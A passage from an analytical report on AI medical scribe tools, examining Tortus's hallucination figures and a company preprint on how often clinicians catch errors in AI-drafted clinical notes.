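This is useful evidence about *g*, although a language model, not a clinician, judged which statements could affect decisions. It contains no figure for *d*. Tortus acknowledges that detecting these errors "largely relies on compulsory user review" but did not report what share of the remaining errors its users corrected. Workshop participants suggested measuring how long clinicians take to edit and approve a note, which would have been a first step.

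Tortus's marketing page *The Shell* reports that its software removes 92.7 per cent of the hallucinations it detects. A buyer could easily mistake this figure for a detection rate. If the software detected half of all hallucinations, it would remove 46 per cent of the total.

*One note in three* cites a preprint by a scribe company's own staff that may be the closest a manufacturer has come to measuring how well clinicians detect errors. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of the company's notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2 per cent of the same notes. If all the automated findings were genuine, the clinicians identified about a quarter of the flawed notes, even though finding errors was their task. But the automated reviewer may have flagged things that a sensible doctor would let pass, and the clinicians were judging notes for a study rather than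 signing them for their own patients. No manufacturer appears to have published a count of the errors clinicians miss when they review its drafts under working conditions.
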